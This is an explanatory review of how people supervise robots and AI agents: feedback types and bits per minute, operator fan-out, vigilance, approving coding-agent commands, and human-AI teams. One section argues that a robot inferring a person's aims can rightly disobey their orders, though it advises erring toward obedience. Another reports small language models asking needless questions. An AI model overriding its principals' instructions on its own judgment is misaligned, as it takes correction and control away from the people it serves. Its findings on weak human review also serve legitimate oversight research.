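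Spoken instructions fit the same scheme. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said that instead. A machine that considers what else the person could have said can therefore rule out standing still. The choice of signal is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off instead of correcting it presumably thought a correction was less suitable. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback in the same terms.

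### Counting bits

Suppose the machine starts with eight equally likely reward functions. Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so the machine needs 3 bits to get from eight to one.

A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most 1 bit, and only if half of the reward functions favour each clip. If a share e of the answers is wrong,

information per answer = 1 + e × log₂ e + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

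which is about 0.71 bits when 5% are wrong. At four seconds each, about what Christiano and colleagues' contractors took, a person gives 15 answers a minute, or about 11 bits.

That rate doesn't last, because the machine soon runs out of new questions. After three well-chosen questions, which take 12 seconds, it has gained 2.1 bits, and the leading reward function has a probability of 0.86. Asking the same three questions again to catch mistakes adds only 0.17 bits per answer, or 2.5 bits a minute.

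A correction with four possible directions gives at most 2 bits. In the example of the soup and the laptop, the person watched for five seconds and steered for two, so back-to-back corrections could give up to 17 bits a minute. But if the robot needs only one correction a minute, it gets at most 2 bits a minute from corrections, plus whatever it can infer from silence.

If each reward function has a different best trajectory, one perfect demonstration could supply all 3 bits. The table shows the most bits per minute a machine could learn if nobody made mistakes. The demonstration times come from Vanc and colleagues' task of touching a point with a probe. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,024 equally likely reward functions.

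| Signal | Time | 10 bits to learn | 3 bits to learn | 1 bit to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 4 s | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Correction, four directions | 7 s | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| Demonstration, joystick | 39.2 s | 15 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Demonstration, guiding the arm | 19.5 s | 31 | 9.2 | 3.1 |

The times come from different tasks, so the exact ranking means little. But demonstrations lose value as the machine learns, because the person has to perform the whole task even if only one thing is still uncertain. A comparison stays useful as long as the machine can find two clips where the person's choice would rule out some of the remaining possibilities.

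The table counts only information about what the person wants. Demonstrations and corrections can also show the machine how to carry out a movement, which matters a great deal if the machine can't yet do the task.

### Asking questions people can answer

Software that picks clips at random will waste many questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives a rule for choosing them:

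information from a question = machine's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

In the example, the machine assigns each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the person errs 5% of the time, those errors account for 0.29 bits, so the choice provides 0.71 bits of information about the person's preference.

An earlier method, volume removal, chose questions whose answers the machine couldn't predict. By that standard, no question is better than showing the same clip twice, because the machine can't predict which copy the person will pick. The newer rule gives this question a value of zero, since the person has no reason to pick either copy. It favours pairs in which the person will clearly prefer one clip, whatever they want, but the machine can't yet predict which. The designer can also subtract a penalty for the time an answer takes,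 and have the software stop asking when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

People can also give richer answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) lets them indicate on a nearly continuous scale how strongly they prefer one trajectory over another. They can also rank trajectories. Ranking three gives at most 2.6 bits, because three items have six possible orders, while picking the best of five gives at most 2.3. In the simulations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), ranking three worked as well as picking the best of five. The person also has fewer trajectories to watch, although putting them in order may take more thought.

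### When the person had fewer options than the machine assumes

The sums for demonstrations and corrections depend on what else the person could have done. Suppose somebody wants their soup brought quickly and without spilling. With a joystick they can move the bowl quickly or keep it level, but not both. They settle for slow and level. The machine is considering two reward functions:

| Trajectory | Reward if the person likes speed | Reward if the person likes slowness |
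|---|---|---|
| Quick and level | 3 | 1 |
| Slow and level | 1 | 3 |
| Quick, with spilled soup | −2 | 0 |

If the machine's model correctly excludes the quick, level trajectory as impossible, the demonstration provides no evidence about whether the person likes slowness. Slow and level scores 3 more than spilling under both reward functions, so the probability of each stays at 0.5. But if the model treats all three trajectories as available, the machine infers that the person rejected the quick, level one. With β = 1, the probability it assigns to the false hypothesis that the person likes slowness rises to 0.88 after one demonstration and above 0.99 after three.

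So the calculation fails when people can recognise good behaviour but can't perform it, because their demonstrations partly reflect the limits of the controls. Corrections made with a device that can't rotate the gripper have the same problem. Comparisons avoid it, since this person would choose a quick, level trajectory over a slow, level one 88% of the time. However, the machine must first be able to produce the quick one.

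In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) measured how much damage it does to assume the wrong set of options. They simulated demonstrations in grids containing lava, where the true reward function penalised lava and delay, and compared a robot that assumed the wrong set with one that knew the right set.

In the soup case, the robot assumed extra options, including one better than anything the person could do, and lost 0.23 points of true reward on average. It lost 2.06 on average when it also left out some options the person did have. The person might choose the less bad of two poor routes when every other route on the robot's list was better. The person's route was the longest on that list and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that they liked both lava and delay.

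A few large losses account for much of that average. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, and the largest was 24.7. Each kind had only 24 runs with mostly random sets of options, so the averages don't predict how often real robots would go wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming too few. That would make the worst case rarer, but it wouldn't help in the soup example.

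People also make mistakes when choosing among the options they have. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when the machine assumes the wrong β. Assuming people are more reliable than they are does much more harm than assuming they are less reliable, because the machine treats their mistakes as what they want. They recommend estimating β separately for each signal by asking people to pursue a goal the machine already knows, or guessing low if that is impossible. They tested this with seven people, using controls designed to make demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the machine learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

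### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues had software choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. At each of ten steps, it picked the request that was predicted to rule out the most reward functions. The people were simulated and made no errors, the tasks were routes across coloured grids, and the results were averaged over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons later. Demonstrations alone ruled out many reward functions at first but then stopped helping, while comparisons alone narrowed the set further but took more steps. Using both gave the fast start of demonstrations and the greater precision of comparisons.

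*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* found a similar reversal in 2026, also with an ideal simulated teacher. When the teacher gave five inputs of a single kind, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible reward functions most, followed by comparisons, corrections and the off switch. With unlimited inputs, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and the off switch. A demonstration shows only the best trajectory from a given starting point, and many reward functions share the same best trajectory. Comparisons can also rank two poor trajectories, or two that start in different places, so they can distinguish between reward functions that demonstrations can't.

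The ranking depends on how well the software chooses its questions. In a simulated world with lava, the off switch beat comparisons when the inputs were chosen at random. Avoiding lava mattered most, and the simulated teacher usually switched the robot off just before it entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. The study also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave some reward functions indistinguishable, so answering questions about one kitchen might never settle a preference that matters only in another.

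*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* includes a proof that collecting demonstrations before comparisons gives at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but the software can use an early one to choose better questions. The proof assumes that the noisy choice model describes people's demonstrations correctly. It also compares orders of the same inputs, so it doesn't show that a demonstration is worth collecting.

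In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people made many errors, even if β was the same for both. A very unreliable demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of trajectories, most of which reveal little. With a comparison, the software can limit the choice to two trajectories that differ in a useful way.

### DemPref with real people

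DemPref, a method developed by Palan and colleagues, learns first from demonstrations and then from comparison questions. It uses the demonstrations to narrow down the plausible reward functions, then chooses questions that distinguish between them. In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions did as well as 30 questions without a demonstration for driving a car, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. On the arm task, where good demonstrations were hard to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

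Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one, DemPref, that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had picked these numbers because the two systems performed equally well with them when a simulated person did the teaching. Participants then watched the robot trained by each system do the task in a slightly different setting. Significantly more of them thought the DemPref robot did better, and significantly more would choose DemPref in future. The robot trained only on demonstrations often avoided the obstacle so strongly that it never tried to reach the target.

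So, relative to comparisons, real people's demonstrations were worth less than the simulation predicted. Participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use. The software needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for 15 questions, and it couldn't prepare them in advance because each one depended on the previous answer. If answering takes another four seconds and 5% of answers are wrong, the person supplies less than 1 bit a minute, compared with 11 without the wait. According to the Stanford AI Lab, one participant said the system with only demonstrations had taken less human time overall. Faster computing would shorten the wait without changing what people have to do.

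### Combining all three signals

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained one reward function on all three kinds of feedback. Their software learns from comparisons in the usual way. For each demonstration or correction, it makes slightly altered copies and trains the reward function to score the original above them. The method therefore doesn't need a list of everything the person could have done, but it still assumes that their path was better than those close to it. That assumption is more plausible for someone guiding the arm by hand, as people did here, than for a choppy joystick recording.

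A mix of two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons worked better in simulation than six inputs of only one or two kinds. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone or comparisons alone. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing. The simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the robot learned anything, but each correction responded to what the robot had just learned.

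In the user study, 15 people in three groups of five guided a real robot arm. One group taught it to carry a cup close to the table, another to keep its distance from the person, and the third to scoop and pour. Everyone tried four learning methods with six inputs each.

| Method | Inputs | Time from teaching to finished behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unified method | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 comparisons | About 10 minutes |
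| Imitation | 6 demonstrations | About 10 minutes |
| Reward learning from demonstrations | 6 demonstrations | More than 15 minutes |
| Method designed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons | More than 15 minutes |

The unified method came closer to the ideal trajectory than both slower methods on all three tasks. Its advantage over imitation was significant only on the task of keeping a distance from the person. Participants thought the unified method learned best, but didn't find it significantly easier to teach.

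The methods also differ in how they learn, so we can't tell from the user study how much of the advantage comes from mixing signals. The simulation is better evidence because it kept the learning method the same. In the user study, people using either of the two methods with six demonstrations could have corrected part of a movement instead. They chose to keep demonstrating the whole task because the robot was still far from what they wanted after two demonstrations, and corrections are a natural choice only once most of the movement is right.

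### Minutes instead of answers

These experiments mostly hold the number of inputs equal, or choose numbers that should work equally well. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that gives demonstrations, corrections and comparisons equal amounts of human time. Jeon and colleagues mention that software choosing between signals could take people's time into account, but they didn't test this.

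The four seconds per comparison may also be optimistic for robots. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, timed two other ways of judging behaviour. One group of 20 people scored a robot's performance, and another estimated what percentage of the task was complete. Thirty judgements took 23 minutes 10 seconds for the scores and 22 minutes 3 seconds for the estimates, or about 45 seconds per judgement. At that speed, a person would answer fewer than two comparisons a minute.

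The wording of a question can matter as much as how quickly people answer it. The two kinds of judgement took about the same time but conveyed different information. In a second experiment, people watched a robot drop a cup at the start of making tea, then carry on with the other steps. At the end, the average quality score was 91 out of 100, while the average estimate of progress was 23%. A machine trained on the quality scores might learn that dropping the cup hardly matters.

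Tang and Zhi's experiment with automatic switching, which recorded how long operators spent in control, comes closest to an equal-time comparison on real robots. By its figures, corrections raised the average success rate by roughly 24 percentage points per minute of steering, and extra demonstrations by about 3. The robots could already do part of each task, which favours corrections. The figures also leave out the time operators spent waiting to take over. This hardly matters if operators can do other work until the software alerts them, but if they have to watch every attempt, corrections gain far less per minute.

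## How much supervision can one person sustain?

An operator's time has two parts: acting, which includes steering, answering questions and resetting the scene, and watching for the moment to act.

In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a set-up for testing robot policies, one operator looked after three robot stations at once. Resetting the scene and scoring the result took about ten seconds per attempt, or roughly seven hours for 2,520 attempts. That total excludes the time operators spent watching every station throughout every attempt.

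Training a robot can reduce how much a person has to control it without reducing how much they have to watch it. *Mulligan* (2026) describes robots that learned three tasks, including threading a nut, while an operator supervised all 1,009 attempts and took over when the policy failed. The operator and robots together completed 98% of the attempts. The share of time under human control generally fell from one round to the next, but the operator still had to watch every attempt in the last round.

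### How many robots per person?

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple limit called fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep running:

fan-out = (unattended time + helping time) / helping time

If a robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can supervise at most (9 + 1) / 1 = 10 robots. Doubling the unattended time to 18 minutes raises the limit to 19, and so does halving the helping time to 30 seconds.

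An operator can reach the limit only if the robots ask for help one after another. In practice, some requests overlap, so some robots have to wait. The table shows what happens if both times vary randomly around their averages (following exponential distributions) and the operator helps one robot at a time. The last column counts every robot as working unless it is waiting for help.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Robots working on average |
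|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.8 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 8.3 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 9.8 |

Going from 10 robots to 15 adds only 1.5 working robots, and leaves the operator with about a minute of rest per hour.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes a similar calculation from measurements on a real robot, which needed 21 to 45 seconds of help in runs of 17 to 41 minutes. Ten such robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. Fan-out would then exceed 30 robots even on the most demanding task. But the measurements come from one robot at a time, and according to the paper, averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

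Waits can matter even when the total help needed is small. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that share a hospital's staff. The help they needed rose from about 29 minutes a day with one robot to 96 to 100 minutes with four, less than 7% of a day. Yet robots in fleets of two waited an average of 1.86 to 2.80 minutes for support, depending on how the software assigned deliveries. Every fleet had more late deliveries than a hospital with human porters alone, although with two robots the increase was only 0.37 percentage points overall and 0.82 for urgent deliveries. The paper attributes the increase to human support and queues, not to robots running out of power.

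### Letting the machine ask

In HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot and decides when to take over. This is hard to extend to many robots. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the usual cue for taking over is stalled progress. Someone who glances at a dozen screens in turn may not notice that a robot is stuck.

Alternatively, the machine can ask for help. ThriftyDAgger, a method from 2021, does this when the situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by training several versions of the policy and checking how much their actions disagree, and risk by estimating the chance that the robot will succeed from its present position. The designer sets a limit on human help, and the software adjusts its thresholds to stay within it. Fleet-DAgger applies the same idea to several robots and operators by assigning the available people to the robots it ranks as most in need of help. *Value as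 Memory* (2026) lists two newer systems, SiriusFleet and ARMADA, that also ration human attention.

As robots improve, a larger share of such alerts are false. Suppose a monitor raises an alert in 90% of attempts that would fail and in 5% of those that would succeed. If robots fail in 10% of 1,000 attempts, the operator gets 90 real alerts and 45 false ones. If they fail in only 1%, the operator gets 9 real alerts and about 50 false ones. The monitor's error rates haven't changed, but the share of alerts that are false has risen from a third to about five in six.

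Some real alerts may also be unnecessary, because the robot would have recovered by itself. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) checked for this by replaying 40 randomly chosen situations, each with and without human help.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines human watching with automatic requests for help. Two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among the robots, resets the scenes and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs help. The other sits at a virtual-reality station and takes control of that robot. Good remote operators can take weeks or months to train, so this division spares them the walking and resetting. The key presses also provide training data for a model that predicts when a takeover is needed. Sensor recordings from each key press serve as examples of trouble, and recordings from normal operation serve as examples of no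 trouble.

The robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks. Six robots per person is a modest ratio, but the person on the floor does more than wait for failures. By watching many attempts, they learn which situations the policy handles poorly, and they can set up those situations on purpose so that the remote operator's corrections address them.

A machine that asks only when it is uncertain will miss cases where it is confident but the person wants something else. For example, a robot may have put cups on the left side of the table hundreds of times without failing. Nothing about the situation is new or risky, so it won't ask someone who would prefer the cup on the right.

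### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Driverless taxis use machine-requested help on public roads. The car sends a remote helper a question, such as how to get past a blocked lane, and usually continues to do the driving itself.

In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, one helper could serve 25 to 50 cars by the fan-out formula. Cruise said it had roughly one helper for every 15 to 20 cars, which left some capacity for simultaneous requests. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

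Waymo told US senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not all the cars are on the road at once, so there are fewer cars in use per helper. The 70 excludes people who do other work for the fleet, such as going out to stranded cars.

### Ninety-six robots without corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, reports on a much larger fleet of robot arms. In the biggest run, 96 robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box. During the run, people marked each attempt as a success or a failure, watched for safety and reset the scenes, but gave no demonstrations or corrections.

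The policy had already learned from demonstrations and from corrections on up to 16 robots. In the new stage it learned from the fleet's own successes. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds recorded shortly before the end and looked for similar moments in successful attempts. It then trained the policy more often on what the robots had done in those moments. The success rate on two robots not used in the training rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

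The table shows how the success rate on this task depended on the number of robots, with the same practice time per robot.

| Robots in training | Learning from corrections | Learning from the fleet's own successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | – |
| 4 | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| 32 | – | 92.5% |
| 64 | – | 95.0% |
| 96 | – | 98.3% |

The columns can't be used to compare the two methods at a given fleet size, because corrections started at 1.7% and learning from the fleet's own successes started at 79.2%. Learning from the successes of four or eight robots made the policy worse. With corrections, the policy improved little between 8 and 16 robots, and its success rate at assembling a stool fell from 80.0% to 63.3%. The researchers suggest that people may have been unable to monitor and correct so many robots at once, though the data also changed in other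 ways.

In recordings from the earlier stage, people controlled the robots 39.9% to 74.6% of the time, depending on the task. When the researchers later collected data with the improved policies to test a rival method, people were in control 2.4% to 21.0% of the time. For phone packing, the share fell from 58.4% to 4.5%. The earlier recordings include only successful attempts, many of which may have succeeded because a person took over, so the real drop was probably smaller.

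The paper doesn't report how many operators the 96-robot run required, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The fleet completed 24 attempts a minute, so people had to judge 24 results and prepare about 24 scenes every minute. At ten seconds per attempt, as in *ArmnetBench v0.1*, this would keep four people fully occupied. Laying out the phone, charger, cable, case and manual probably takes longer, and at 30 seconds per attempt the work would need twelve people.

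Human work also limited how much the robots could practise. The whole fleet stopped for an hour during the operators' lunch break. Outside that hour, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time. Faults accounted for only 1.3% of robot time, so most pauses had other causes, such as waiting for a reset.

### How attention fades

A person who has time to watch may still fail to notice a problem. NASA-TLX scores from a short experiment don't show how well someone can keep watching for hours.

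In Norman Mackworth's classic study, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, although the task had not become harder. Remote robot operators often do similar work. According to *Attune* (2026), they spend long periods monitoring camera feeds, either continuously or by waiting for alerts, and a badly designed interface can misdirect their attention and make it harder to remember what they saw.

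Alerts remove the need for constant watching, but someone who has been doing something else needs time to work out what is happening. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 miles an hour. When the car signalled them to take over in non-emergency conditions, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer if they had been busy with another task. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. A robot arm can usually stop and wait for its operator, so a slow response is much less dangerous.

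### Approving one command after another

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and approved or rejected its requests. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

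About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more other requests. This looks like the decline that Mackworth found, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk.

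Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so a low score for human reviewers helped its case. But the reviewers scored 13.6%, and they could do much better in a less artificial test and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. The low rate for permission requests doesn't prove that people were careless, because most commands are safe. A plan contains more choices to disagree with than a single command, and plans come up less often, so people may also read them more carefully. This fits the evidence that people make most of the planning decisions in coding sessions.

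Many users reduce the number of permission requests themselves, so a safeguard that interrupts people too often can end up giving no protection. By Anthropic's figures, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or the requests to approve shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### Watching software agents

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each did 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. In ten standard tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, the agent worked for 93.1 seconds on average and the person for 23.9. In tasks that people chose themselves, the averages were 71.7 and 13.8 seconds.

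Fan-out would allow one person to supervise about five agents on the standard tasks and six on the others. But people often stepped in because of something they saw the agent do. Sometimes it had made an obvious mistake, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for a product. In other cases, watching helped people realise what they wanted. Someone who asked for toothpaste, for example, might not think of naming a brand until the agent was about to pick the wrong one. A person busy supervising four other agents would have noticed the mistake only after the purchase.

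Guo and colleagues also found that people supervised in four different ways. Some rarely stepped in, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some took control often and alternated with the agent, and some made short, early corrections and then let the agent continue. The researchers trained models to predict when a person would step in, including separate versions for different styles. Their timing test penalises a false prediction more the earlier it comes before the real intervention. When they used these models in a live web agent to decide when to involve the person, people rated the agent 36.8% more useful.

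Longer tasks bring a different problem. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day and often wait several minutes for them. Ten said they often watch the agent in case it goes wrong. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants usually found the agent's record of its work hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time.

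Leaving the agent unattended also caused problems. Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. They couldn't tell whether they would have to step in within seconds or in an hour, and they often stayed away longer than they had intended. When they came back, they had lost track of what they and the agent were doing. Total unattended time therefore overstates how much other work a person can do, because people get less done in several short, unpredictable gaps than in one long one.

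Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side chat that lists decisions the agent has made and lets people ask about the task without interrupting it. In a test, 16 people switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported more mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

An agent can also take up attention by asking unnecessary questions. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to send the draft addressed to Sam and asks which one the user means, even though there is only one. Four of the five small language models studied asked a question in response to 82% to 93% of clear requests, and the fifth did so about a third of the time. These rates don't describe agents in general, because the researchers tested 13 families of models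 and kept only those that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted.

Four of the five models asked questions even when their internal activity indicated that the request was clear. When the researchers' software detected both that a request was clear and that the model was about to ask a question, it changed the activity so that the model would act instead. This removed more than half of the burden on a simulated overseer. Telling the model in its instructions not to ask needless questions made the burden worse.

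Their measure of burden includes both watching and acting:

burden = (attempts watched + 2 × interventions) / all attempts

An overseer who watches 40 of 100 attempts and steps in during 30 has a burden of (40 + 2 × 30) / 100 = 1.0. If the agent improves until it needs no interventions, the burden is still 0.4 unless the overseer also watches less. Zavattari and colleagues' simulated overseer watches less as its trust in the agent grows. But failures in unwatched attempts don't add to the burden, so a low burden can mean either that the agent has improved or that nobody is checking its mistakes.

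## Which channels still work when the machine is more capable than the person?

Even an attentive person can make things worse if the machine is better at the task. An operator who takes over from a skilled robot may replace a good movement with a clumsy one, and a person judging two attempts may prefer the worse one. Whether a channel still works depends on what the person must know to use it and on what the machine does with the input.

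### Three conditions

A person's input can improve a machine's behaviour only if the person notices that something is wrong and knows a better action, or can at least tell which outcome is better. The machine also has to treat the input as evidence about what the person wants, rather than ignore it or work around it.

What happens to these conditions depends on what the machine is better at. It may be more skilled, like a robot that carries soup faster and more steadily than anyone could with a joystick, while the person still knows best where the soup should go. Or it may predict what the person wants more accurately than their own commands express it. For example, a robot that has served someone breakfast for a year might correctly treat a push towards the salt as a slip.

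| Channel | Person must notice | Person must know | Machine's use of the input | If the machine has more skill | If it also predicts aims better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | While driving | Every movement | Obeys | Works, but wastes the skill | Works, but repeats the person's slips |
| Corrective intervention | In time to act | A better movement (takeover) or direction (nudge) | Depends on the training method | Nudges can help, takeovers may do harm | More interventions are needless |
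| Shared autonomy | During the movement | The goal | Depends on the arbitration rule | Works well if the goal is on the machine's list | The machine may override commands, rightly or wrongly |
| Comparison | Afterwards | Which result is better | Learns from every answer | Works if the difference is visible | Adds little until the aims change |

If the machine's only advantage is skill, shared autonomy and comparisons lose the least value, because the person supplies only a goal or a verdict and the machine handles the movement. In a takeover, the person has to supply a better movement, which a less skilled person often can't do. But someone who is worse at the whole task may still give some useful corrections. In the SAPS experiments, a strong policy did slightly better with occasional steering from an expert who, working alone, did worse than the policy, though the gain was small enough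 to be luck.

### When the machine has a reason to disobey

It is harder to handle a machine that knows a person's aims better than the person does. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that if a person's orders sometimes contain mistakes, a robot that infers what the person wants can always do better than one that follows the orders literally.

Suppose someone asks for either the left or the right cup, and names the wrong one 5% of the time. From past experience, the robot gives the right cup a prior of 0.1. The person asks for the right cup, so

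P(wants right cup) = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68

and the robot should obey. With a prior of 0.01 the result is 0.16, and the robot should bring the left cup. If its numbers are correct, it will be right to disobey 84% of the time.

But the numbers may be wrong. If this person names the wrong cup only once in a thousand requests, the probability that they want the cup they named is 0.91, and the robot has probably overruled someone who meant what they said. The prior may also be out of date, for example because the cup is for a guest. Milli and colleagues found that the robot performs worse when it has a wrong model of what the person cares about or of how rational they are. They suggest that robots could decide when to obey but should err on the side of obedience. This advice matters most for behaviour that nobody can specify, because the machine's model is then likely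 to lack something, as it did when the robot had no concept of a laptop.

### When the weaker partner has the last word

Many experiments outside robotics have tested what happens when a person can overrule a more skilled machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares results across tasks using g, the difference between two average results divided by their typical spread.

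On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were stronger (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Two of the tasks used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's advice. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with advice, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

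A simple calculation shows how an overseer can become harmful without getting any worse:

change in accuracy = machine's error rate × share of errors the person fixes − machine's success rate × share of successes the person spoils

A person who fixes 60% of the machine's errors and spoils 5% of its successes adds about 12.6 percentage points to accuracy when the machine is right 73% of the time, but takes away about 1.8 when it is right 95% of the time. The person begins to do harm when the machine is right more than about 92% of the time. As the machine improves, its remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower the break-even point.

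In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The agents may have misread some papers, but the researchers' small spot checks found few errors, and the earlier analysis, done by hand, reached a similar result.

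People gained most over working alone when the AI was better at the task than they were. They also did better, relative to both the person alone and the better of the two alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That second finding is exploratory, because the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

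These experiments mostly measured skill, because the researchers had a standard for a good answer before anyone took part. Whether a review is fake, for example, doesn't depend on what the participant wants. But when someone chooses a bite of food or a comfortable gait, their own preference determines the right answer, so the machine can't be more capable in the same sense. The results are a good reason not to let a less skilled operator redo a robot's grasp, but they give little reason to stop asking the operator what the robot should pick up.

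### Chess teams of unequal strength

Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments let people play with the help of a program. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams of people and programs consistently took first place, although the programs were already stronger than any human. The players said they knew where their program was weak.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams by pairing Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them. A team's score was its share of wins, with each draw counting as half a win.

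When the two team members, Maia and Leela, were about equally strong, Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored 0.48 to 0.50, depending on how far ahead the engine searched. A manager trained only on which member's choices led to better results reached 0.54. The engine was a far better player than either member, but it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. The trained manager learned how the two members would continue.

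The researchers then paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. In the more unequal teams, neither manager did better than Leela alone. But a simulated oracle, which played out the rest of the game after each option, still made large gains while rarely choosing Maia's move. So Maia could still help in a few important positions, but the managers couldn't tell which ones. The oracle knew how the opponent would reply, so no real overseer could expect to match its score.

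The stronger partner can also adapt to the weaker one. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess engines for teams in which a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak member plays it, so a brilliant move does little good if the weak member can't follow it up. The weak member was a version of Maia trained on games by players at about the 20th percentile.

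Their best design for this game considers who might make the next two moves, one for each side, and chooses the move with the highest average chance of winning. It took 66.5% of the points against a team of Leela and the same weak player, but only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. On average, its own moves were worse than Leela's by 0.21 percentage points of winning chance, but its partner's moves were better than those of the other team's weak player by 0.84 points.

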